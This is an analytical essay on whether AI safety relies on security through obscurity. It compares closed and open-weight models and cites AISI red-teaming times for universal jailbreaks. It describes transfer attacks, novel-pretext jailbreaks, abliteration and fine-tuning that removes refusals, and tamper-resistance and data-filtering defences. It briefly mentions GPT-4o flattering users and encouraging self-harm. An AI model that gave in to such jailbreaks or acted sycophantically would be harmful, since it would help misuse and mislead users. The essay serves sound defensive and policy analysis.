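The system prompt is the easiest case. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a non-profit that catalogues software risks, warns developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or as a security control. Attackers can work out most of the prompt's rules without seeing it, by talking to the model and noticing what it refuses. In one of OWASP's examples, a bank's chatbot has a prompt that limits transactions to $5,000 a day. If only the prompt enforces the limit, a customer can exceed it by persuading the chatbot to ignore it. The bank could safely make the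 limit public if its payment system enforced it. OWASP therefore tells developers to keep passwords out of prompts and to enforce permissions in ordinary software outside the model.

Filters are harder to classify. A filter that searches for forbidden words depends on keeping the list secret, since anyone who has it can avoid those words. A filter that reliably recognised a forbidden subject in any wording would lose little if its design became public. Real filters fall somewhere between, and an outsider can't tell where without testing them.

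Keeping the design secret doesn't prevent such testing, and attackers can do it too. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) takes the old computer security rule that the design of a security mechanism should not be secret and applies it to machine learning. It describes how an attacker can query a hidden model, train a substitute on the answers, search the substitute for inputs that fool it, and try those inputs on the original. This often works because different models make many of the same mistakes.

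A family of defences called gradient masking comes close to pure obscurity. A gradient shows how small changes to the input would change the model's output, and attackers use it to search for an input that fools the model. Gradient masking distorts the gradient to misdirect this search. The inputs that fool the model still exist, however, and an attacker can look for them using a substitute model with undistorted gradients.

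Secrecy about training methods protects a developer mainly from its competitors. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) puts the computing cost of training a leading model at $10 million to $100 million and cites a projection of $1 billion to $10 billion in the coming years. Someone who steals the method still has to pay for the computing. But the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls over time. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and by September 2022 an equally powerful model was theoretically available for $450,000. Keeping a method secret may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but it doesn't make the developer's own model harder to misuse.

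### Controlling access is not obscurity

Most of the measures that protect weights inside a company are ordinary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving staff only the access they need and only for as long as they need it, verifying their identity with physical security keys, and having a team watch for unusual behaviour. It adds newer techniques such as encrypted processing, which protects the weights while a computer is using them. The document is public, but reading it doesn't give a thief a security key, so these measures meet Kerckhoffs's requirement that a system stay secure even when its design is known.

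The same goes for the accounts through which customers use a closed model. A user who knows exactly how the developer detects abuse and bans accounts can still lose their account. If they can open another under a false name an hour later, the developer's access control is weak, which is a different fault from obscurity. Better identity checks would fix this, whereas publishing the weights would remove the control altogether.

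Critics who define security through obscurity as hiding "capabilities" miss this distinction. By that definition, a pharmacy relies on security through obscurity when it keeps morphine in a locked cabinet. Critics can still argue that access is too restricted, or that a few companies shouldn't control all of it, but Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't apply to either complaint.

A safeguard is security through obscurity when understanding it is enough to defeat it. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to break into a particular kind of computer but complies when the user says the request is for a novel. The refusal works only until people find the excuse. The developer is therefore relying on a secret, perhaps without realizing it, and any customer could discover the secret by accident.

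### A stolen model is not a lost key

In Shannon's terms, the weights resemble the message more than the cipher or the key. An army that encrypts its letters isn't practising security through obscurity, even though it can't make a letter secret again once the enemy has read it. The comparison is imperfect because the weights also contain part of the protection. As *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, safeguards such as limits on content are often in the weights, so a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version.

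An army can replace a lost key, but a developer can't disable a stolen copy of its model's weights. Those weights are the product of enormous spending on computing, data and research, and *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes earlier work warning that a thief could in some cases use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

The file is also easy to copy for someone who can reach it. Seger and colleagues noted in 2023 that weights usually took up less than 256 gigabytes and that people could share them untraceably. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and a week later the weights were widely available online. Kerckhoffs had a similar worry about how many people in an army had to know its cipher.

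According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. The LLaMA leak presumably doesn't count because Meta had shared the files itself. The lack of confirmed thefts is only partly reassuring, since a thief would have no reason to disclose one. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and says that some protective measures, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years. Some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

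Researchers have tried to give weights something more like a key. *Structured access* (2022) describes methods that train a model to perform well only when its input includes a secret key, which the developer can store on trusted hardware. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) uses a small set of the model's most influential weights as the key. Without them a leaked file is much less useful, and the developer can limit later updates to these weights so that every new version stays locked to outsiders. But the method assumes that the key is stored safely, and its designers haven't analysed attackers who exploit knowledge of how the key was chosen, which is the kind of attacker Kerckhoffs had in mind. Even a perfect version of the method wouldn't protect a copy that somebody had already unlocked.

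A developer of a dangerous model has good reason to keep the weights secret, but no good way to recover if they leak. Even if the developer follows Kerckhoffs's principle in how it guards them, its plan can still depend on the weights never leaking.

### The case for learning from computer security

Hall and colleagues make the most careful case for applying the security field's experience to AI. They are interested in transparency in general, not just in protecting models from attack. Like Kerckhoffs, they accept keeping some secrets but object to relying on secrecy, and they add that secrecy encourages bad habits.

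Hall and colleagues draw three parallels between security and AI. People in both fields build systems too complicated to describe completely. Security engineers deal with this by writing threat models, which state what a system protects, against whom and under what conditions. A good threat model is just as clear about what the system does *not* protect against. Hall and colleagues find much less of this in AI, where researchers tend to define what a method guarantees and give less attention to what it leaves out. They would like a reader who thinks of a new threat to be able to look up whether the developer claims to have dealt with it.

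The second parallel is the value of outside scrutiny and established ways to report its findings. Hall and colleagues see AI companies repeating the security industry's early mistakes, as terms of service forbid useful research and some developers have targeted researchers for their work. The third parallel is public trust. Most people can't evaluate encryption or a language model, and often can't avoid systems that use them, so they depend on experts being able to check those systems. Civil engineering and medicine have certificates, trials and regulators for the same reason.

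Hall and colleagues use anonymisation as their case study. Companies and governments once published supposedly anonymous records, including Netflix viewing histories, and researchers showed that they could identify people in them. Doubters had raised concerns well before, but people took the risk seriously only after seeing working attacks. Researchers then developed differential privacy, a mathematical framework for measuring how much a published result can reveal about any one person. This history supports the case for open research. But as Hall and colleagues admit in passing, nobody could take back the data already published. Model weights can't be taken back after publication either.

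They list four ways in which AI poses new problems:

- **Training data.** Security engineers can usually separate a system's design from the private data it handles. A model's behaviour comes from its training data, so outsiders can't fully analyse the one without the other, and publishing the data may violate people's privacy.
- **Disclosure.** If a model reveals text it has memorised, it is unclear whether the finder should tell the developer, the owner of the text or the people it describes, and their interests may conflict.
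- **Trade-offs.** Protecting the privacy of training data can make a model perform worse, and the choices are probably more complicated than the usual trade-offs in security.
- **Metrics.** Developers train models to score well on measures that stand in for what they really want. Publishing a measure can make it easier to game and therefore less useful, and Hall and colleagues know of no good equivalent in security. (Secret test questions raise a similar problem.)

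They also answer several objections to transparency. They respond to the worry about trade secrets by arguing that the security industry became more open without collapsing. They answer the complaint that AI moves too fast for careful review by saying that security engineers learned from expensive failures to slow down. They note that people affected by important automated decisions have claimed a right to know how those decisions are made, and that people made similar demands about voting machines and other government technology.

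Their answer on misuse is less convincing. Criminals use encrypted messaging and Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which website, yet security researchers overwhelmingly support developing both, because the function that hides a criminal also protects a dissident. This argument is reasonable for privacy tools, but it works for AI only where the ability that causes harm also protects people from that harm. That is plausible for finding software flaws but much less so for making a pathogen. Hall and colleagues accept that the answer depends on context, and that fears of AI threatening humanity's existence have no counterpart in security.

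Their four differences don't include the difficulty of repairing a model. They mention it only when briefly comparing AI with other fields, citing a suggestion that AI may resemble biosecurity more than cybersecurity because flaws in both are hard to fix. It deserved more attention, since the case for letting outsiders find flaws depends heavily on somebody being able to fix them.

### Where models differ from software

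A programmer who read the faulty OpenSSL code behind Heartbleed could see that it never checked the length of the text. Researchers can't find a model's flaws this way by reading its weights, which are billions of numbers. No single number shows that the model will give dangerous advice to a person who claims to be a novelist, so researchers have to experiment on the model to find out. Having the weights makes more experiments possible, such as retraining the model to see what it might be capable of, but it doesn't let thousands of volunteers check the model by reading it.

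Seger and colleagues distinguish discrete bugs, such as a faulty login page, from complex safety problems, such as an ability that nobody knew the model had. Outsiders can find many discrete bugs through a closed service, especially if the developer pays for reports, although full access would help them find more. Complex problems benefit more from access to weights, because some behaviours appear only after someone has modified the model. Seger and colleagues oppose releasing the most dangerous models, so this is a substantial concession to advocates of openness. Seger and colleagues hope to meet the need by giving selected researchers deeper access without a public release.

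Flaws are also harder to fix in a model than in conventional software. Adding the missing check fixed Heartbleed, but a biased answer may come from patterns spread throughout the training data, and removing all of them may be impossible. Because a model's outputs vary, a developer may not be able to rule out every bad one. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document. Models have trouble distinguishing these from the user's instructions, and no small correction solves the problem. Retraining can make a particular failure rarer without eliminating it.

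The repair then has to reach users. When a developer replaces a closed model on its own servers, every customer gets the new one. A developer can also publish an improved open-weight model, but it can't make anyone delete the old one. Seger and colleagues point out that a software update usually protects the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to a model often takes away something the user could do before. Their example is an artist who wants to keep generating nudes, but someone planning a crime has a stronger reason to keep the old version.

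Seger and colleagues slightly overstate the contrast between software and models. They describe software patches as easy to distribute through automatic updates, but elsewhere say that developers who build on open-source software usually fail to install fixes. The long record of unpatched software supports the second description, so for honest users the difference between software and models is one of degree. This doesn't hold for malicious users, because an attacker can't stop a bank from updating its software but can easily decline to update their own copy of a model.

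The most important difference is what the attacker wants. Breaking a cipher defeats its owner's purpose in using it, but somebody who uses a model to plan a cyberattack may not need to break anything, because the model may be working well. In Anderson's calculation, attackers and defenders searched the same program for the same bugs, and each bug the defenders fixed left one fewer for the attackers. If the danger is a useful ability and the attacker has the weights, the defenders have no bug to fix, so they have to protect possible targets, such as hospitals' computers or the companies that make DNA to order.

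Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that openness favours attackers more in AI than in software, though they expect the balance to vary between models. They also thought in 2023 that models were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. Their argument was about what to do once models became that capable, and it doesn't imply that every release of weights is a mistake.

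### What carries over

A recent theoretical result helps to separate the sound part of the analogy from the rest. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model hackers who choose which systems to examine. Some report the flaws they find, and others exploit or sell them. The criminals tend to gain more from a discovery, and closed systems cost more to examine. Let $V$ be the value of finding a flaw, $P$ the hacker's chance of finding it first, $z$ how strongly the reward motivates that hacker, and $k$ the extra cost of examining the closed system. A hacker prefers the closed system when

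$$zV_{closed}P_{closed} - k > zV_{open}P_{open}$$

Suppose $VP$ is 3 for the closed system, which has fewer people competing to break it, and 1 for the open one, and that $k$ is 10. A researcher with a motivation of 2 would expect to lose 4 on the closed system and gain 2 on the open one, so she examines the open one. A criminal with a motivation of 8 would expect to gain 14 on the closed system and 8 on the open one, so he attacks the closed one. Secrecy has therefore deterred the researcher, who would have reported the flaw, without deterring the criminal, who will exploit it.

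Park and Park prove that criminals are the first to find the flaw in a larger share of closed systems than their share of all hackers, and in a smaller share of open ones. If there are enough hackers, and criminals are over-represented enough among the most motivated, a criminal is also more likely to find the flaw first in any closed system than in any open one. The result improves on Anderson's tie between open and closed systems in one respect, because it allows secrecy to affect who looks for flaws. But it assumes that at least a few well-meaning hackers can examine open systems for free, which may be optimistic for models that need expensive hardware to run.

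Park and Park say that AI companies have adopted the security-by-obscurity story to justify keeping models secret. But their result doesn't show that the companies should release weights. Their analysis leaves out what happens after someone discovers a flaw, and a flaw reported in an open-weight model may stay in thousands of copies. They also don't consider attackers who want to use a system rather than break it. And their definition of an open system includes one whose owner promises not to sue researchers and pays them for reports. A company can do both, and so lower $k$ for well-meaning researchers, while keeping its weights private.

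The analogy is therefore strongest for safeguards. Developers should design filters and refusals on the assumption that attackers will learn how they work, state which attackers these safeguards aren't meant to stop, and let outsiders try to break them. A developer may still keep some details secret to slow attackers down, much as a company may move its logins to an unusual port. But if the developer won't let even trusted outsiders examine a filter because the filter would stop working once they understood it, the developer is relying on obscurity and should expect to need a replacement soon.

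## Are closed models harder to misuse than open ones?

The best-defended closed models are much harder to misuse than open-weight ones, but expert testers keep getting past their safeguards. Most of the advantage comes from the developer running the model itself, which lets it notice misuse, ban the user and repair the safeguard. Nobody can do this for copies that other people run on their own computers.

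### How long closed safeguards hold

A jailbreak is a way to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, which makes it more useful to someone whose project requires many exchanges with the model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, works with leading companies to test their safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tried. The answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

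The systems differed greatly in how long they held out. Xander Davies leads the institute's red team, whose job is to attack AI systems as a criminal might. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, compared how much expert time his team needed:

| What the team compared | Weaker defence | Stronger defence |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Two kinds of request to the same model | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
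| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Davies credits the improvement to companies' spending on defences, such as separate programs that look for harmful conversations. More capable models aren't automatically safer. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

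The pattern continued in 2026. AISI's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had identified for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot. It adds that the team got another system, which the reporters agreed not to name, to give instructions for making a lethal mixture at home.

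Six or seven hours isn't long, but Davies's team does this for a living, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. The figures also leave out the risk of getting caught. A developer could notice someone sending forbidden requests for seven hours and close their account, which testers working with the company presumably don't have to worry about. Even an answer that breaks the rules may be wrong, or useless to someone without training.

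On the other hand, once one person finds and publishes a jailbreak, novices can copy it until the developer responds. The 10-minute attack in the table used a weakness that was already public. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so expert time may become a less useful measure.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

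On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* traces the concern to researchers at Amazon, who reportedly told Anthropic first.

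Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic says the jailbreak demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also says that the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but if its description is accurate, the jailbreak was a weak reason for a recall.

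The company also complained that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. AISI's results support this. If every system it tested has had a universal jailbreak, a rule against even narrower jailbreaks would leave very few systems on the market.

The suspension shows that a closed model can be withdrawn even after it has reached many people. No government could have done this to an open-weight model. Advocates of openness may count that in their favour, since customers lost a working tool for nearly three weeks over a flaw that may have been trivial. The control was also crude, because Anthropic could cut off all its users but couldn't tell which of them the order covered.

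### After a safeguard fails

Developers usually act against individual users and withdraw a model only as a last resort. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Anthropic's disclosure that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

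Anthropic could do this because the conversations passed through a service it oversees. However, a company can report only the misuse it notices, so its bans show that monitoring catches some people who misuse the model, but not what share.

The developer of a closed model can also undo mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI also released in 2025. People download it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI couldn't have reversed that release.

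Some closed services give customers more control than others. A developer may let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) without giving them the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who removed a closed model's trained protections through such a service. A provider that monitors for this can at least detect it and cut off access.

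### What users can remove from an open-weight model

Filters and monitoring usually run as separate programs beside the model. A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, and honest businesses may want them, but others can leave them off. The developer also can't monitor use, because it never sees what people type into a model running on their own hardware.

Trained refusals do come with the download, since they are in the weights, but they don't remove the model's underlying knowledge. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from trillions of fragments of text. Developers add refusals later, in a much shorter stage that trains the model to withhold some of that knowledge. A user who trains the model to stop refusing therefore doesn't have to teach it subjects such as chemistry.

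In an early demonstration, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta released in 2023, for less than $200 worth of computing, according to Toh and Jain. That model is now obsolete, but removing refusals has become routine. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the word "abliterated", meaning their tendency to refuse has been removed. Many of these are probably variants of the same few models. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

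Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for malicious tasks, tested the result, and decided that releasing the model wouldn't add substantially to the danger from existing models. That was a sensible test, because evaluating the original model's safety reveals little about what people can turn it into. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that hundreds of abliterated versions have appeared since. They object that OpenAI judged the risk by its own rules without outside oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without publishing comparable evaluations.

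Users can sometimes misuse an open model without altering its weights. Mindgard jailbroke Kimi 2.6, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, and says the model then produced information about bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard reported the problem to Moonshot but had heard nothing back when CBS News published its article. Mindgard sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from alarming results. AISI's record also suggests that a closed model might have failed too. The difference is that Moonshot couldn't have repaired the copies people already had.

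The published summary of Davies's talk says open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, but he doesn't give that figure in the talk. A single ratio is also misleading, because keeping a model closed makes strong safeguards possible, but the company still has to build them. AISI found that open-weight models took much less time to compromise than well-defended closed models, but about the same time as closed models from less careful developers. Times were also similar for requests that even a careful developer hadn't tried hard to block.

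Some users weaken an open model's safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* cites research showing that harmless-looking fine-tuning can do this without standard tests revealing it. Licences that forbid misuse aren't much help because they are hard to enforce. People allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition.

The best evidence that modified open-weight models cause harm comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that these models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. This shows that people with bad intentions will use altered models that are good enough for their purpose. It doesn't show that text models will lead to biological attacks, which require far more than a model that doesn't refuse requests.

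### Safeguards meant to survive release

Researchers have tried to build safeguards into the weights that are harder to remove. In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the attack makes less progress. A related approach, unlearning, is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a model.

Neither approach has worked very well. Attackers have typically undone such protections within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Özcan and colleagues note complaints that these methods weaken useful abilities or fail against determined attackers, but think it is far too early to dismiss them. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the job burdensome.

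Filtering the training data is more promising, at least for biology. A model can't be prompted to reveal something it never learned, and an attacker has to teach it the subject instead of just removing its refusals. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this by removing text about areas of biology that have both peaceful and harmful uses, then training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. To save computing, they used a keyword search to pick out suspicious documents and a trained classifier to examine only those more closely. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

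The filtered models knew little about the topics that stood in for biological weapons knowledge, but their general abilities were unaffected. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens (fragments of text) from papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological risk. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, far longer than the earlier methods. The filter also removed much harmless text. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group involved, takes this as encouraging in its own account of the work, *Deep Ignorance*, because the models performed well anyway and a better filter could remove less harmless text.

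The attack was long by the standards of the field, but it wasn't expensive. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (3 \times 10^8) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. A chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second would finish in about nine hours. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can resist an attacker with a small budget, and leaves open how it would fare against a rich one. The filtered models had another weakness, which is that they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool.

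Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found one version ineffective for gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering seems to work for whole scientific fields, but not for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity. In October 2026 AISI reported on filtering in open-weight protein models, which learn from biological data instead of ordinary text. It found the method effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The models are too different for this to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but it is a reason not to rely on one good result.

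Mistakes in filtering are also expensive to correct, because a developer may not discover that a filter missed something until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. The filter has to handle many languages and text that is harmful only in some contexts. Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because models can sometimes infer information that no single training document contains.

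Hacking is the hardest case to filter for. A developer can leave out much of virology and still have an excellent programming assistant, but it can't easily separate the skills of attacking software from those of defending it. Someone who understands why OpenSSL's missing length check was dangerous can fix it, but can also look for the same mistake in unpatched programs. Casper and colleagues list separating such skills as an open problem. A model that reasons well about code might also work out many attacks without having read about them. This is a problem for open-weight developers, because filtering has worked best for biology, while many current worries concern hacking.

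A developer can also offer a model through its own service first, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later. Casper and colleagues call this staged deployment. It lets the developer discover some problems before publishing the weights, which is irreversible, but it doesn't make the released model harder to alter.

### Banning customers, and everyone else

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, doubts that a developer's power to cut off users is worth much. He writes that this power comes from the contract for using a company's service, not from the model itself, so it applies only to that company's customers. He says the people Amodei worries about were never customers. Several of the companies that publish leading open-weight models are mostly outside the US government's reach, and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models, so he concludes that there is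 no single kill switch.

He is right about the kill switch, but wrong that dangerous users are never customers. Anthropic banned users of its service over possible biological weapons work. Some would-be attackers evidently prefer a good closed model to any they could run themselves, or lack the hardware or skill to run a comparable one.

A better version of Krikorian's argument is that banned users can switch to an open-weight model. The ban then protects the public only to the extent that the closed model is better at the harmful task, and only until open models catch up. AISI largely accepts this. It expects the cost of reaching a given level of ability to keep falling, so safeguards on the leading models can only delay misuse. It calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and possible targets can prepare.

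The buffer's value depends on whether anyone uses the time. Six months is enough for companies to repair a lot of software. The existence of open models is a poor reason to release the weights of a more dangerous one, because the release would end any remaining delay.

Krikorian also points out that one developer can use an open model to build a scam-call operation while another uses the same model to build a nurses' advice line. He uses the example to argue that the software around a model matters more than the model, which is often true. But the example also shows the limits of voluntary safeguards. The people running the advice line will want controls on what it says, while the scammers will choose software without them. The developer of a closed model can impose some controls on both.

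### If someone steals the weights

A thief who copied a closed model's weights could use the model outside the developer's control, so how well keeping a model closed protects against misuse depends on the company's security.

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes five security levels that RAND, an American research organisation, proposed in 2024. The first level should deter hobbyists, and the fifth should withstand the world's most capable attackers, with measures comparable to those that protect nuclear weapons. According to Google's documentation, Gemini 2.5 was aligned with the second level. Outsiders can't tell exactly which level most companies meet, but this suggests that at least one leading developer was far from ready for an attack by a determined foreign intelligence service.

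AI Frontiers also lists several security incidents. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Neither incident is known to have involved the theft of model weights, which a company couldn't undo by changing a password.

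Even so, a stolen model may not spread as widely as a released one. A government that stole a leading model would probably keep it to itself, both to preserve its advantage and to hide the theft. That could be a disaster if the government is the main threat, but it wouldn't give every amateur access to the model. A criminal gang might post the file online, with much the same result as a release. The possibility of theft is a good argument for better security, and it weakens the case for building very dangerous models at all, but it doesn't show that a developer may as well publish the weights.

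### How much does secrecy contribute?

If a company published the complete design of its filters but kept the model on its own servers, attackers would find weaknesses sooner, perhaps much sooner. The company could still ban them and install a better filter. Secrecy about how safeguards work probably doesn't delay experts much, since Davies's team has needed at most several hours for the tests described above. It may delay novices longer, because they could otherwise follow the published design.

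If a company released a model's weights but kept its filter designs secret, that secrecy would not protect against misuse, because anyone could run the model without the filters. Most of the protection a closed model offers therefore comes from the developer's control over its use, which depends on keeping the weights secret.

Critics can reasonably ask companies to reveal much more about their safeguards, and companies can just as reasonably refuse to release the weights of a dangerous model. But a company that keeps its weights private gets little security from doing so if it barely monitors its service or leaves a known jailbreak unfixed.

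## Do attackers or defenders gain more when capable models are open?

Defenders gain a lot from an open-weight model when they can fix the weaknesses it helps attackers exploit in time, as they often can with software. Biological attacks are much harder to defend against because a vaccine takes far longer to produce and distribute than a software update. Openness therefore probably favours attackers in biology once models can give them practical help. Experts disagree about how close models are to that point.

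### What decides who gains

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. Researchers who published similar models replied with arguments borrowed from computer security: attackers could easily build their own, defenders needed to study the threat, and security through obscurity didn't work. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether such arguments hold for AI.

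Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps attackers little if they could have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from one another, or if they lack the skill, money or equipment to use it. It helps most in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", where people are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers publish. A new scientific idea mostly helps experts, code helps people with less skill, and model weights help people who couldn't afford to train the model.

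Like attackers, defenders benefit from published knowledge only if they didn't already have it and can use it. They also need a fix that works and a way to get it to everyone at risk. Both are usually available for software flaws, since a company can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand. Knowledge of how to enrich uranium is worse still, because a centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour defend against one.

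Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often be hard to patch, like a flaw in physical locks, because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and no software update can change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Software that detects AI output helps only partly, since attackers can train their models to evade it.

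They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only security, and said that the other benefits of publishing might still justify it. Their argument applies less clearly to hacking, the main worry in 2026, than to fake voices, because defenders can patch each flaw that a model finds, though the model can keep finding many more.

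### More dangerous than what?

Any useful technology helps some criminals, so the harm people could do with an open model isn't a good measure of the harm its release causes. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose measuring marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow. Their method has six steps, which they applied to the automated search for software flaws:

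| Step | What they found in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| **Name the threat** | Hackers, from individuals to governments, use a model to find flaws |
| **Describe the existing risk** | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw |
| **Describe existing defences** | Defenders use similar tools, pay bug bounties and protect systems in layers |
| **Look for evidence of added risk** | No known case of criminals succeeding at this with an open model |
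| **Ask how easily defences could adapt** | Models can improve defenders' tools as well |
| **State the assumptions** | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools, and will use them |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier to produce and no good defence was in sight. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly completed some of the steps. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove those studies wrong, but it means the studies couldn't establish an added risk by themselves.

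Several of Kapoor's co-authors worked for organisations that publish open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but their method could just as well show that a release is dangerous. Its results depend heavily on what the open model is compared with. An open model may add little to what a closed model of equal ability can do, but the closed model's developer can ban a user who asks it for help with a crime. Kapoor and colleagues say that analysts should check how well such safeguards work instead of assuming that a closed release is safe.

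They also say that the method can't reveal risks nobody has thought of and doesn't weigh risks against benefits. The table's verdict on cyber risk is also dated, because it rested on the absence of known cases and on defenders' better access to tools, and both can change within months.

### The gpt-oss tests

OpenAI made this kind of comparison before releasing gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss as this attacker would, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores.

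The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its abilities. For biology, they trained it to answer expert questions and find mistakes in laboratory procedures while browsing the web. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

The biology training worked fairly well, but the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on three of four internal tests and beat it by one point on the other. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points above an open DeepSeek model with web access. It was still worse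 than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

The hacking training achieved very little. In simulated company networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The altered model mostly failed through ordinary mistakes, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach. An attacker could keep trying, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75 per cent of the professional-level puzzles would take 367 attempts. That many attempts is feasible for someone searching downloaded code, but likely to attract attention on a live system.

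OpenAI accepted that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models. The comparison with other open models probably overstated gpt-oss's relative risk a little, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other models the same malicious training. But they used fairly simple tools and small collections of training tasks, so a real attacker might have made gpt-oss more capable than they did. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for the steps of an attack, and a good score doesn't show that a novice could carry one out.

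A comparison made at release also doesn't show what later fine-tuning might add, and most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

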